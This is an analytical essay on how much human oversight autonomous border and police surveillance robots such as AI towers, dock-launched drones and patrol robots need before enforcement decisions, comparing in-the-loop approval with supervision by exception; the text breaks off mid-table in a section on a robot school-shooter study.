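# How much human oversight autonomous field robots need when they support enforcement decisions

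## The robots, the decisions they feed and the ways people supervise them

Border agencies, police forces and security firms use autonomous field robots to watch more ground than their officers can cover. A field robot is a machine that senses and acts with some autonomy outdoors or in public places. Field robots include drones, robots that walk or roll, and towers that steer their own cameras. Most of these machines gather information. They detect movement, distinguish people from animals and vehicles, keep a camera on a person and send an alert, a message that an officer should look at something.

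An alert may lead to an enforcement decision, which is an official choice that affects a person, such as whether to follow, identify, stop, search, detain or use force on them. Few of these machines carry weapons, so the practical dispute over oversight is mostly about how much finding, sorting and following a machine may do before its operator must agree. The operator is the person who watches, directs or approves the machine's work.

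### Surveillance towers

The US government has been putting sensors and cameras along the border since the 1990s, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, now runs the effort. Reason's *Homeland Security Is Spending $1 Billion on 'Autonomous' Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) traces it from a first system in 1997 to SBInet, a planned "virtual border fence" that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) abandoned in 2011. Someone in a control room has to point a plain tower's camera and watch the screen. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told The Markup (2024) that the defence company Anduril then introduced towers whose software does both jobs. Anduril's competitors have been trying to catch up since.

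The Marshall Project (2026) describes an autonomous tower near Redford, Texas, as a shiny pole on a hilltop, perhaps 30 feet high, with long-range video and thermal and infrared sensors. According to Rahman's *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (2026), radar picks up movement, the camera turns towards it, and an algorithm works out whether the object is a person or a vehicle. Agents then get an alert and make the final decision about what the tower has found. CBP's own privacy analysis, quoted in EFF's *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* (2026), states that the software determines whether the object is a human, an animal or a vehicle "without operator intervention", then sends its location and images to operators "for adjudication and response". The tower also stores each event under its own identifier, so an operator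 can replay it and investigate or dismiss it.

A sensor in the ground can also start the sequence. A CBP slide that The Markup obtained shows the sensor alerting a tower, whose software identifies, classifies and tracks the object before a person looks at a picture and takes over.

The newest towers do the same job at longer range. GDIT, a part of the defence company General Dynamics, builds towers 80 or 120 feet tall that run on solar panels and batteries. In FedScoop's *New AI-powered surveillance towers are coming to the southern border*, a company vice-president says they have detected and tracked objects up to eight miles away in tests and can track hundreds of targets at once. These are the vendor's figures, and we would need separate evidence to know how often the towers are right. The executive also says GDIT wants the software to learn, with help from operators, whether a person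 is carrying a weapon or a large backpack. That would change the towers' function, because they would sort people by how suspicious they look as well as tell people from animals.

Tracking a target raises a similar issue. CBP wants to put an Anduril tower above San Clemente, a Californian city of 62,000 people about 75 miles from the border, to watch for boats carrying migrants. City officials asked for a ban on surveillance of residential streets. According to EFF, CBP offered to configure the tower to avoid scanning them but refused to commit to this in a contract, because a smuggling event that began at sea might continue into the neighbourhoods and the tower might keep tracking it. The setting would therefore limit where the tower looks for new targets, but not where it may follow one it has already found.

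### How many towers there are

Published counts of the US towers range from 803 to 890, but they don't all cover the same set of towers. The lower figure comes from the *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), published in June by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It is the number of towers in the field under the Integrated Surveillance Towers programme, which CBP formed in 2022 by merging four older programmes: the Autonomous Surveillance Towers, the Integrated Fixed Towers, the Remote Video Surveillance System and that system's northern-border counterpart. The 803 therefore includes towers of every type, and fewer than that were autonomous from the start.

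GAO also gives 830 once, in a passage on the programme's history, and Reason and *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders* (Gullo, 2026) both use that figure. The 830 is probably 803 with the last two digits swapped, because CBP officials told GAO that they would add 1,497 new towers to the existing 803, which makes exactly the 2,300 that the programme expects to have deployed by March 2034.

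The highest figure, 890, is a planned total that FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border* took from the White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027. It includes 95 towers that CBP expects to build in the coming year. Without them, the total is 795, close to GAO's count. FedScoop describes all 890 as autonomous, which seems inconsistent with GAO's list of types unless FedScoop means what the towers are intended to become.

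CBP's target is now about 2,300 towers, up from a notional 350. All of them must have autonomous functions, a condition that Congress attached to new funding in 2025. CBP will buy long-range autonomous towers, mainly for coasts and waterways, and refit the ones it has. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) reported in March that DHS planned to upgrade 148 towers with AI during the year and add 50 new ones. CBP has set aside $1.297 billion for the towers in its spending plan (CBP, 2026). GDIT, Elbit Systems of America and Advanced Technology Systems share a separate contract worth up to $1.8 billion over 14 years (Government Technology, 2026).

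GAO found that the programme had operated since 2022 without an approved baseline, the document that sets a programme's goals for cost, schedule and performance. The older towers had met their three key requirements, for detection, availability and data transmission, but testing for the future deployments had not begun when GAO collected its data in 2025. CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, told lawmakers in April 2026 that four vendors had since passed an "autonomy test" in which agents and outside validators took part.

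Every tower also produces alerts that someone has to read. On the northern border, specialists watch the video feeds, and GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) found that the agency has had trouble filling those posts.

### Drones that launch from a dock

Border and police drones have mostly had a pilot nearby. DVIDS's *Texas National Guard drone teams support border partners, strengthen Guard readiness* (2026) describes a typical case. A homeowner near the Rio Grande reported two people moving through the brush at night, and Border Patrol agents searched on foot without finding them. A soldier and an airman then launched a drone, scanned the riverbank with its thermal camera and watched the feed on a tablet. The crews look for suspicious activity themselves and report it to the agents, who decide how to respond.

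The Border Patrol also has small drones. Defense Daily's *Small Drones Improve Border Patrol’s Operations But Limitations Exist, DHS IG Says* reports that the department's inspector general credits them with giving agents a quick view of a situation at low cost, but also lists technical failures and an ageing fleet. Agents already use the drones alongside the towers. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Border Patrol* describes a sequence with a person involved at each handover, in which a tower in Arizona detects movement, a dispatch centre passes the information to agents in the field, and the agents launch a drone to learn more before deciding what to do.

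A dock removes some of those people, because nobody has to drive out with the drone. It is a weatherproof box that houses and charges the drone and opens to let it take off. Police call this use of docked drones "drone as first responder", because the drone is often the first thing to reach the scene of an emergency call. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for law enforcement agencies, contrasts it with the older practice, in which a local pilot launches the drone from a patrol car for a search or a tactical operation. The guide attributes the growth of these programmes largely to slow response times. In New Orleans, for example, the average police response time rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes.

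Such programmes are spreading to sheriffs and border towns. The Forsyth County Sheriff's Office in North Carolina has installed three docks, which the maker says cover up to 200 square miles (DroneXL, *Forsyth County Sheriff Builds First U.S. A2Z AirDock Drone Network*, 2026). Police in Laredo, Texas, said in 2025 that they would use drones to respond to emergencies within seconds (Axios, *Cops, cartels and the new drone wars on the border*, 2025). A docked drone can typically take off, fly to a set point, return and recharge by itself. It sends people live video and a location.

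### Ground robots

Ground patrol robots have legs or wheels. Four-legged models, such as Boston Dynamics' Spot and Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, can handle stairs and rough terrain. An officer usually steers one remotely from a handset (teleoperation), but the robot keeps its own balance and can repeat a recorded route. In 2022, DHS's research directorate publicised trials of the Vision 60 for border work.

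Wheeled robots need flat ground and are used in car parks, shopping centres and stations. Knightscope's K5, an upright machine roughly as tall as an adult, patrols autonomously, films its surroundings and sends video and alerts to a guard or control room. New York's police tried one in the Times Square subway station from September 2023, with an officer alongside. These robots cannot arrest anyone, but they can patrol where no officer is present and call one to the scene.

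### From detection to force

Enforcement with these machines starts with detecting movement and then classifying its source as a person, an animal or a vehicle. The next step is to identify the person, which means establishing who they are, or at least that they are the person the officers are looking for. Vendors and agencies often write "identify" when they mean only "classify". The difference matters because a tower that has "identified" a human in this sense has not established who that person is or why they are there. The later steps are following the person, sending officers, and then the steps officers take face to face, which are stopping the person, detaining them and, at the end, using force.

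The burden on the person rises along the chain. Someone detected by radar loses little and may never know about it. Someone followed by a drone for an hour loses some privacy, and someone detained by officers loses their liberty. As the burden rises, the work usually shifts from being done mostly by machines to being done almost entirely by people. One exception came in 2016, when police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive charge they had mounted on a bomb-disposal robot, though officers chose to do so and steered the robot themselves.

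A minor step can still determine a serious one. An agent sets off to stop someone because a tower labelled a shape as a person. A missed detection does its harm at the same early step, because nobody goes to look for a person no alert has reported. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) investigates why the technology does not catch people before they die. It begins with José Morales Bernal, who walked through the desert of southern New Mexico in April 2024 within range of three towers. His crossing should have set off a series of alerts and human responses, the same process that leads to both arrests and rescues.

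### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe how much control a person has over a machine's action, such as a docked drone launching when a tower raises an alert. With a human in the loop, the drone stays in the dock until an operator approves the launch. With a human on the loop, it takes off by itself while an operator watches and can call it back. With a human out of the loop, it takes off and nobody can intervene in time, either because no one is watching or because the action is over before anyone could react.

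Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens showed in 2000 why these labels are too coarse to describe a whole system, such as a tower or a drone, though people tend to use them that way. Their paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divides what a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a tower that steers its own camera and labels what it films has highly automated acquisition and analysis, but almost no automation of choice if it then waits for an agent to choose a response.

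The model also has a ten-level scale for how far the choice of actions is automated. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 5, it suggests one action and carries it out if the human approves, which puts the human in the loop. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before it acts, which puts the human on the loop. At level 7, it acts first and then informs the human, who is on the loop if they can still halt or reverse the action when the message arrives, and out of the loop otherwise. At level 10, the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

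To set the level of automation for each stage, Parasuraman and his co-authors first ask how the automation affects the human's performance, including workload, situation awareness and complacency. They then ask how reliable the machine is and what the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, similarly separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, so that permission for one does not become permission for the next.

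### One request, step by step

On 6 November 2026 the Border Patrol published a request for information on dock-launched drones. As Rahman describes the plan, a drone would be in the air within five minutes of an alert from a tower or another sensor, with a goal of three. It could then detect, identify and track "items of interest", including people suspected of crossing illegally. It could follow several at once, by day or night, then return to its dock to recharge.

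CBP had not decided to buy or deploy any such drone. Its request for information is market research, and it may use the replies to plan a purchase. ExecutiveGov's *CBP Seeks Drone Dock Systems for Border Patrol* (2026) adds that the agency may invite some vendors to demonstrate their products at their own expense, with no promise of a contract. The table therefore shows how the chain would run if CBP bought what the request describes.

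| Step | What the machines would do | What people would do | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The tower's radar picks up movement and its camera turns | Nothing yet | Out of the loop |
| Classify | The tower's software labels the object and sends an alert | Check the label against the images | Out of the loop until the alert arrives |
| Launch | The drone leaves its dock on the alert | Recall it, if someone is watching | On the loop |
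| Follow | The drone finds the target, points its cameras and tracks | Watch the video, and end the tracking if they see reason to | On the loop, after a start outside it |
| Identify | Supply images | Judge who the person is | The person decides |
| Send officers | Supply a location | Choose whether to go, and how many | The person decides |
| Stop, detain, use force | At most, keep filming | Decide and act | The person decides |

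The plan departs most from present practice at the launch, since agents in Arizona decide when to launch their drone and under the plan an alert would launch it automatically. The obvious reason is speed. But an operator who needed 30 seconds to confirm from a photograph that the tower had found a person would use only a tenth of the five minutes, or a sixth of the three-minute goal. Approval before launch would therefore be feasible wherever an operator was free to look. Where posts are empty or one operator has a queue of alerts, a rule requiring approval would keep the drone grounded until an operator was free.

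Following a person is the step that deserves the most care. It is already an enforcement decision, and the drone would begin before any agent had agreed to it, because in Rahman's account the drone locates its targets and points its cameras at them before it alerts anyone. The drone may also follow the wrong person. Someone walking at five kilometres an hour covers about 400 metres in five minutes, and more while the drone is on its way, so the drone has to search rather than fly straight to the spot that the tower reported. The first person it finds may be a hiker or a rancher whom the tower never recorded, and the video of that person would look just as convincing to the agent who receives it.

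ExecutiveGov lists the drone's response to losing its radio link among the things the demonstrations could test. A human on the loop needs that link to see what the drone is doing and to call it back. If the link fails, the operator is out of the loop, and the drone does what its maker programmed it to do, whether that is to stop following and fly home or to keep following.

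## The case for a human decision before every enforcement act

The drone in the Border Patrol's request would start following someone before any agent had agreed to it. Supporters of the first of three main positions on oversight would forbid this. They want a human in the loop at every step that affects a person, from following them to using force. They would still let a tower turn its camera towards movement and label what it films on its own, since neither step does much to the person being filmed. Four arguments support this position, but not all of them apply equally well to every step.

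### Suspicion and force need judgment

An officer needs a reason to suspect a particular person before stopping them, and has to fit any use of force to the situation. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might make a suspicion unreasonable or a level of force excessive. Software responds to the facts its makers designed or trained it to pick up, whereas a person can notice that something unforeseen matters. If all this is true, a person has to make each judgment.

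A man walking north at two in the morning, a mile from the border, may be a smuggler, a rancher checking a fence, or someone who has run out of water. A tower would correctly label him as a person in each case. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a medical example of the same problem. A program may estimate a treatment's risk by assuming that blood transfusions are available, which is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. A doctor who knows the patient can correct the estimate.

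The claim about software is the weakest part of the argument. Crootof and colleagues, who take no side on whether to delegate decisions to machines, grant that algorithms can consider more factors than people and treat similar cases more consistently. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, thinks programmers could fairly easily build in the factors that matter when deciding whether to use force, such as whether a suspect is armed, obeys orders or has bystanders nearby. But he assumes a near future in which robots sense, think and act almost as well as people. The argument from judgment therefore applies to today's machines, and it will weaken as they improve.

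### The person should be able to answer back

According to the argument from dignity, the state owes anyone it treats as a suspect a chance to explain themselves to somebody who can understand the explanation and change the decision in response. That duty would remain even if the machine made no mistakes. Crootof and colleagues describe critics' objection that an automated system deals only with a person's "data shadow", the record that sensors and databases hold about them. They also cite a study by Martin and Waldman that offers some evidence that people care about this. Participants saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the origin of the data mattered far more to them.

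The strong form of the argument is that a human's involvement makes a decision more humane in itself. The weaker form is that it does so only if the human does something useful, such as taking account of the person's circumstances or letting them contest the decision. I find the weaker form easier to defend. It strongly supports requiring a human decision before a stop, a search or an arrest, where an officer can ask a question and listen to the answer. But an operator who approves a drone flight from a control room can't hear the person on the ground, who has no way to say that they live there. The argument therefore does little to support requiring approval before a drone follows someone, unless the drone carries a microphone and a loudspeaker and the operator uses them.

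### Someone must be able to refuse

A machine can follow its instructions perfectly even when the instructions are wrong. Suppose a supervisor tells a drone unit to follow everyone who leaves a particular church. The drones would do so, but an operator who had to approve each flight could refuse.

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air-defence officer, made the best-known refusal to act on a machine's output. He judged that a warning of American missiles was probably false and, against his orders, decided not to respond with force. He learned twenty minutes later that he was right. Crootof and colleagues compare his case with that of the captain of the USS John McCain, who distrusted his destroyer's faulty navigation system and often ran it in manual mode. That mode switched off safeguards, and in 2017 the ship collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors.

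An operator can therefore also be wrong to refuse. If an operator wrongly declines to follow a smuggler, the agency loses an arrest, which supporters of requiring a human decision can accept. It is much worse if an operator wrongly declines to look for someone lost in the desert.

### Someone must answer for the act

A person whom officers wrongly follow or detain should be able to find out who chose to do it, and why. The machine cannot be held accountable, and its designers and buyers can answer only for the system as a whole, because they never made a decision about that person. So unless someone decides at the time, nobody can answer for the particular act.

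Crootof and colleagues think the human in the loop might legitimately be responsible if that human had the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Otherwise, the operator may take the blame for the people who designed, bought or deployed the system.

### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control combines the arguments from judgment and answerability. Campaigners and governments adopted it in the debate over autonomous weapons before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing. They adapted these from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person is morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

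Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, and would respond differently if those reasons or facts were different. For example, a detector tracks the presence of children if it would report them when they were there and not when they weren't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail, but was picking up the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

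Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The same person must understand both, so nobody meets the condition if the programmers know the system's limits but leave responsibility to its users, and the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

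A border agency may use a drone to follow someone because that person seems to have crossed illegally. A drone that would follow a rancher just as steadily doesn't respond to that reason. Circumstances may also change during the flight. If the person collapses, the purpose should change from pursuit to rescue, and if the person walks into a house, the case for continued filming is much weaker. An operator who approves the launch from one photograph can catch some mistakes at the start, but somebody has to keep watching to catch later changes.

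The drone could also fail the tracing condition because "identify" is used loosely to mean "classify". An engineer who knows the difference may assume that agents will check who the person is, while an agent who takes the word literally may assume that the machine has already done so. Training the agent who presses the approval button might correct this misunderstanding, but adding the button alone would not.

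People can also disagree about whose reasons the system should track. In San Clemente, city officials wanted the tower to respect residents' privacy, while CBP wanted to be free to keep following a target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave such disputes to a prior moral judgment about which reasons are relevant. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose. The drones outside the church could meet both conditions, so the case for a human decision also needs the argument from refusal.

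The theory only partly supports the position, because it does not always require approval at the moment of action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a machine from a distance and in advance, through its design, its surroundings and the rules for its use. One of their examples is a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists but has a separate lane. By the same reasoning, a drone that followed people only inside a fenced site closed to the public might not need approval for each flight. The case for asking an operator first is much stronger in the open country near the border, which ranchers, hikers and residents use.

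### What the human is there to do

Requiring a human to approve each step leaves the human's job undefined. Crootof and colleagues list nine jobs a human in the loop may do and point out that each needs different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who gives reasons needs insight into the machine's decision but not the power to change it. A person who is there to absorb blame needs only to be present. The table applies their list to a drone that follows people.

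| Job | What the operator might do | What the operator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the machine | Notice that the drone is following a rancher | Clear images and the power to call it off |
| Take over when it fails | Bring back a drone that has malfunctioned | A working link and manual controls |
| Give reasons | Explain why the drone followed this person | A record of what set off the alert |
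| Protect dignity | Listen to the person's explanation | A way to talk to them |
| Answer for the outcome | Accept responsibility for a wrongful pursuit | Power, information, judgment and time |
| Show that the agency has done something | Sign a form | Nothing beyond being there |
| Slow the system down | Limit how many people the drones follow in a night | An approval step that nobody can skip |
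| Keep a human job | Fill the post | Nothing beyond being there |
| Connect people to the machine | Pass locations to agents in the field | The drone's feed and a radio |

Most calls for human approval aim to catch errors, and there is evidence that it helps. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, against 44% of those with a human reviewer. The comparison wasn't controlled, so the cases that went to reviewers may have differed from the rest. Even if review accounts for the whole difference, nearly half of the reviewed accusations were still wrong.

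Requiring human approval also slows the system down, which may be important for surveillance. If an operator has to consider each person before a drone follows them, the agency can't follow everybody. Software that can track hundreds of targets at once removes that limit. An approval rule may therefore protect people even when the operator never spots an error, though an agency can undo that protection by hiring more operators or letting them approve targets in batches.

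Some concerns fall outside all of these jobs. Crootof and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop of police face recognition might catch misidentifications but would probably not make the police more accountable or reduce the power the technology gives them. Similarly, requiring approval before each drone flight would not settle whether a town should have the drones at all.

### Two proposals for police and border robots

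The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* proposes rules for drones, legged robots and other mobile surveillance machines. Under them, no force by such a machine would count as reasonable, even if an officer controlled it completely. The machine could not detain or arrest anyone, or threaten to, and would have to stay at least two feet from people. It could drop food, water or medical supplies, and connect someone to an officer by audio or video if it signalled when the connection began and ended.

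These rules limit what the machines may do even with human approval. The memo explains that approval alone would not be enough, because a robot could kill or injure someone on a routine border patrol without violating the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as long as a human had "meaningful control" of the robot. The memo is less clear about whether robots may follow people. Its conclusion rules out pursuit, but its draft rules don't mention it, so an agency could adopt them word for word and arguably still send a drone after someone.

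Sinclair starts from the principle that the more autonomous a police robot is, the less lethal it should be. He would ban robots from patrolling the streets without a human partner and ban any use of force from high-flying surveillance aircraft. A remotely piloted or semi-autonomous robot working with a human partner could use force, including deadly force, if its human operator made the decision. A fully autonomous robot could not carry weapons designed only to kill, but alongside a human partner it could use less-lethal ones, such as a Taser, without an operator approving each use.

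That last permission conflicts with the position that a human must approve every enforcement act. A Taser shock is a serious use of force, and Sinclair accepts that such weapons can kill. He relies on the assumption that the robot would sense and decide at least as well as a human officer. Until someone demonstrates this, supporters of prior approval have good reason to reject the permission.

It is also unclear how his rules would classify the docked drone. He separates a robot's independent patrol from a response to a specific incident, and a drone that takes off on a tower's alert looks more like a response. The two proposals clearly disagree on force. The Dallas police's use of a robot to kill a gunman in 2016 could be lawful under Sinclair's rules if it was reasonable, because officers made the decision, but the memo's rules would forbid border agents from doing the same.

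### Approval can become a formality

An operator with a long queue of alerts can approve each one without looking at it. The agency can then say that a human made every decision, when in effect the machine did. This may be worse than having no approval step, because human approval makes a doubtful system look respectable. Ben Green, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, makes this argument about government algorithms in general. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns against scapegoating the people involved.

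Supporters can reply that this is a reason to improve the approval process. For face recognition, Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could set a minimum accuracy for the software, train the reviewers, protect their independence and audit the results. An agency could do the same for drones, and could also mix in known false alerts and count how many its operators approve. Experiments on human checkers raise doubts about whether this would be enough.

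I think the reply works for rare decisions. A police force that uses a robot to apply force a few times a year has time to decide carefully each time. The reply works less well for following, which would be routine, and CBP already struggles to staff its video feeds on the northern border. If the agency required strict approval without enough staff, operators would be under pressure to approve quickly, and the rule would provide little real oversight.

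### Delay can cost lives

A person with heatstroke may die while a drone waits in its dock for an operator. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites an American Civil Liberties Union report on migrant deaths between 2010 and 2021 that involved an on-duty CBP officer. In 22% of those deaths, the cause was medical distress that began before the officer arrived. Faster detection might have saved some of these people.

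The same report attributes 44% of the deaths to pursuit by agents on foot or in vehicles, so speed in enforcement has its own dangers. Supporters of prior approval can also argue that it applies only to enforcement, which doesn't include bringing someone water. But nobody knows at launch whether a flight will lead to rescue or enforcement, because the same drone can find a dying man or a man running from the Border Patrol.

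One compromise is to let the drone take off and look without human approval, but to require approval for the steps that burden people most, such as continuing to follow someone who shows no sign of distress. For this to work, the agency would have to stop agents from labelling every flight a rescue, perhaps by limiting what they could do with the video.

Delay is a weaker objection to requiring human approval before a robot uses force. Courts give officers latitude because officers often have to make split-second decisions while in danger. Sinclair notes that a remote operator is not in danger and may have more time to think, although he also cites an argument that distance makes people more willing to use force. A bystander may still need immediate protection, but protecting the robot would rarely justify acting before a human could decide.

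### What a real decision requires

An operator's approval is a real decision only if the operator has information, time, competence and the authority to refuse. The information has to cover the person as well as the machine. Before approving a drone to follow someone, an operator would need to know what the tower recorded, whether the drone has found the same person, and what reason there is to suspect them. A "person" label and a confidence score would not be enough. The operator would also need to know how often the system is wrong in similar conditions, such as at night or in heavy brush.

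Whether an operator has enough time to decide depends on the number of alerts as much as on the case. Thirty seconds may be plenty to check one photograph, but an operator who receives four alerts a minute has fifteen seconds for each and no time left to watch the drones already in the air. An agency that wants its operators to make real decisions therefore has to limit the number of alerts each one receives and settle what a drone does when nobody answers. Under this position, the drone would wait or stop following.

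Competence includes knowing how the machine fails. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Crootof and colleagues recount that Boeing had misled regulators about an automated flight-control system, so the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it. The pilots were in the loop but poorly prepared for what the system did.

Authority to refuse is the easiest of the four to grant on paper but withhold in practice. Many US states make doctors consult an algorithm that scores a patient's risk before they prescribe controlled drugs. The company behind it says the score doesn't replace the doctor's judgment, yet a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. A border agent would face similar pressure if supervisors asked about every crosser who got away after a refusal, but never about people drones followed for no good reason.

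## The case for supervising by exception, with tighter control where harm is greater

To make a real decision, an operator needs information, time, competence and the authority to refuse. No agency is likely to provide all four for every alert from every tower. Supporters of the second main position conclude that agencies should reserve them for decisions that could do serious harm. For most other steps, they would keep a human on the loop to step in only when something goes wrong or the machine signals for help.

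Border agencies and their suppliers favour this arrangement, and some researchers who study how people work with machines support the reasoning behind it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advise setting the level of automation at each stage partly by how serious the consequences of a mistake would be, which leads to a graded scheme of this kind.

### What the agencies want

CBP officials wrote in 2022 that they expected new autonomous systems "to reduce the number of personnel required to monitor surveillance systems". In January 2024 they shared that document with contractors, along with a more ambitious aim. They hoped operators would need only to "periodically monitor the system for accountability and compliance", as The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* first reported. At the time, one of the 12 components in CBP's surveillance and communications network was autonomous. By The Markup's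 count, nine would be once CBP carried out its plan.

Jason Owens, then chief of the Border Patrol, gave the same reason. On HSDF The Podcast, a homeland security programme, he said he wanted software to judge whether something was a threat "instead of having a person have to sit in front of every monitor", so that he could put more agents in the field. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, also urged agencies to use autonomous systems where they were short of staff, and named the Border Patrol as an example.

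Officials usually say that people still make the important decisions. In *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, his testimony to Congress as DHS's chief information officer, Hysen (2023) described towers that present possible threats to agents "who then determine what actions may be required next".

*Advanced UAS Border Monitoring* (Larson, Mann and Waddle, 2026), a proposal from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, would automate more of the work. Agents would draw patrol routes, and docked drones would fly them, scan for people and return to recharge. The software would notify staff instantly when it found something unusual. But the drone would upload its data at the dock after each patrol, and the proposal does not make clear whether the software could raise an alert before then. If it couldn't, the operator would be out of the loop for the whole flight and would learn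 about a person only after the drone had left them.

An agency may want fewer operators simply to save money. Justifying supervision by exception requires reasons to think that neither the people under surveillance nor the officers would be worse off.

### People watch empty screens badly

Border cameras mostly film empty ground. One agent may watch nearly a dozen monitors covering hundreds of miles of desert, according to Government Technology. CBP told contractors in 2024 that it was missing too many crossings because agents spent long shifts at their computers. This explanation is plausible, although CBP was accounting for its own failures to companies that hoped to sell it a remedy, and it gave no measured miss rate.

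In 2006 Texas governor Rick Perry spent $5 million on border cameras that streamed to a public website, where volunteers could watch for people crossing. Traffic to the site had fallen steadily by the time the Texas Tribune looked into it three years later, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026). Because volunteers can leave when they are bored and paid staff can't, the episode shows how dull the task is but not how often a trained operator misses someone.

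Software can filter out events that nobody needs to see, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. According to Defense Daily, Anduril's towers alert Border Patrol operators to vehicles and people on foot but not to animals. Operators then judge the events the software has found instead of searching for rare ones themselves. However, nobody reviews what the software discards, and a program that mistakes a person lying under a bush for an animal will repeat the mistake at any hour.

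Supporters also point out that the alternative is often no operator at all. GAO found that at the end of fiscal 2024 the Border Patrol had filled 88 of its 115 northern border posts, or 77%, for specialists who monitor cameras and sensors. In the Swanton sector, which includes Champlain in New York, the rate was 57%. Officials in three sectors told GAO that staffing gaps in their communications centres made them less able to watch the feeds. Where a post is empty, software that raises alerts is better than an unwatched camera, provided that somebody is free to answer them.

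But the Border Patrol could also try harder to fill the posts. Officials in three sectors blamed departures on low pay, and the official in charge of workforce planning told GAO that the agency had no plans to improve recruitment or retention. DHS has since agreed to draw up a plan, though GAO reported in June 2026 that CBP had not fully carried out its recommendations on staffing and performance measures. The shortage is a weak reason to lower the standard of supervision permanently when the agency has done little to fix it.

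Saving labour doesn't guarantee better results either. Defense One cites a 2020 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that towers in some places made it harder for agents to catch people because crossers took detours around them. A 2025 study in the journal *Political Geography* found that people who took such detours lost twice as much water. Neither study examined AI-enabled towers, which might detect people from far enough away to make detours pointless, or might lead people to take longer ones.

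### Attention spent on small decisions

Suppose an operator receives 240 alerts in an eight-hour shift and takes 30 seconds to approve or refuse a drone launch for each. These decisions would take two hours, during which the operator could not properly watch the drones already in the air. If nearly every request is harmless, the operator would also get into the habit of approving them, and might approve one that should be refused.

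Critics of human approval also warn that it can become a formality. Supporters of supervising by exception use this point to argue for asking operators for approval less often. An operator who approved only six steps in a shift could spend 20 minutes on each in the same two hours, long enough to replay the tower's recording, speak to an agent who knows the area and write down a reason.

The attention argument is the best one for this position, but it conflicts with the staffing argument. An agency can use the two hours for better decisions, or cut them and send the operator into the field, but it cannot do both. CBP's stated aims are closer to the second. Hysen told Congress that the towers allow more agents to be out "finding and stopping threats". ExecutiveBiz reports that GDIT's towers rank alerts by priority, which reduces operators' workload and frees agents for fieldwork. To get better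 decisions, an agency would have to keep some of the operators whom automation allows it to remove.

### Sending the robot first

A drone can reach a canyon before the agents do and show them how many people are there and whether anyone seems to be armed. The Washington Examiner's *Empower the Border Patrol with the technology it needs* argues for docked drones and AI-equipped cameras because they tell agents what to expect before they arrive. Larson and his co-authors add that the Border Patrol's drones have cut response times from hours to minutes. They give no data for this, and one of their two references is the drone maker's blog.

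The people officers approach may be safer too. An officer who can see from a distance that someone is unarmed has less reason to arrive with a gun drawn, and one who isn't present can't be provoked into shooting.

These benefits come mostly from having a machine at the scene, whoever controls it. The National Guard team on the Rio Grande got the same view of the riverbank from a drone they launched and watched themselves. Autonomy itself helps when a person would be too slow, the radio link fails or there aren't enough pilots. The safety argument therefore supports using robots much more strongly than it supports leaving them unsupervised.

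### A robot against a school shooter

In a mass shooting, people could die because of a delay of a few seconds. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg (2025), working with Alan Wagner, tested whether a robot without a lethal weapon could slow an attacker down. They imagined that a robot already in the school for another job, such as cleaning, would respond when an alarm or the emergency services activated it.

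The final sample was 150 men from the university, whose average age was 23.5. They wore virtual reality headsets and played a shooter in a replica of Columbine High School, with five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as they could. In the robot conditions, one robot on each floor tried to obstruct the shooter. An "aggressive" robot raced to where its software predicted the shooter would be five seconds later, while a "passive" one followed five metres behind. The robots distracted the shooter by their presence alone, with a siren and flashing lights, or with a siren, lights and smoke. Each condition had 30 participants.

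| Condition | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, presence alone | 32.1 |
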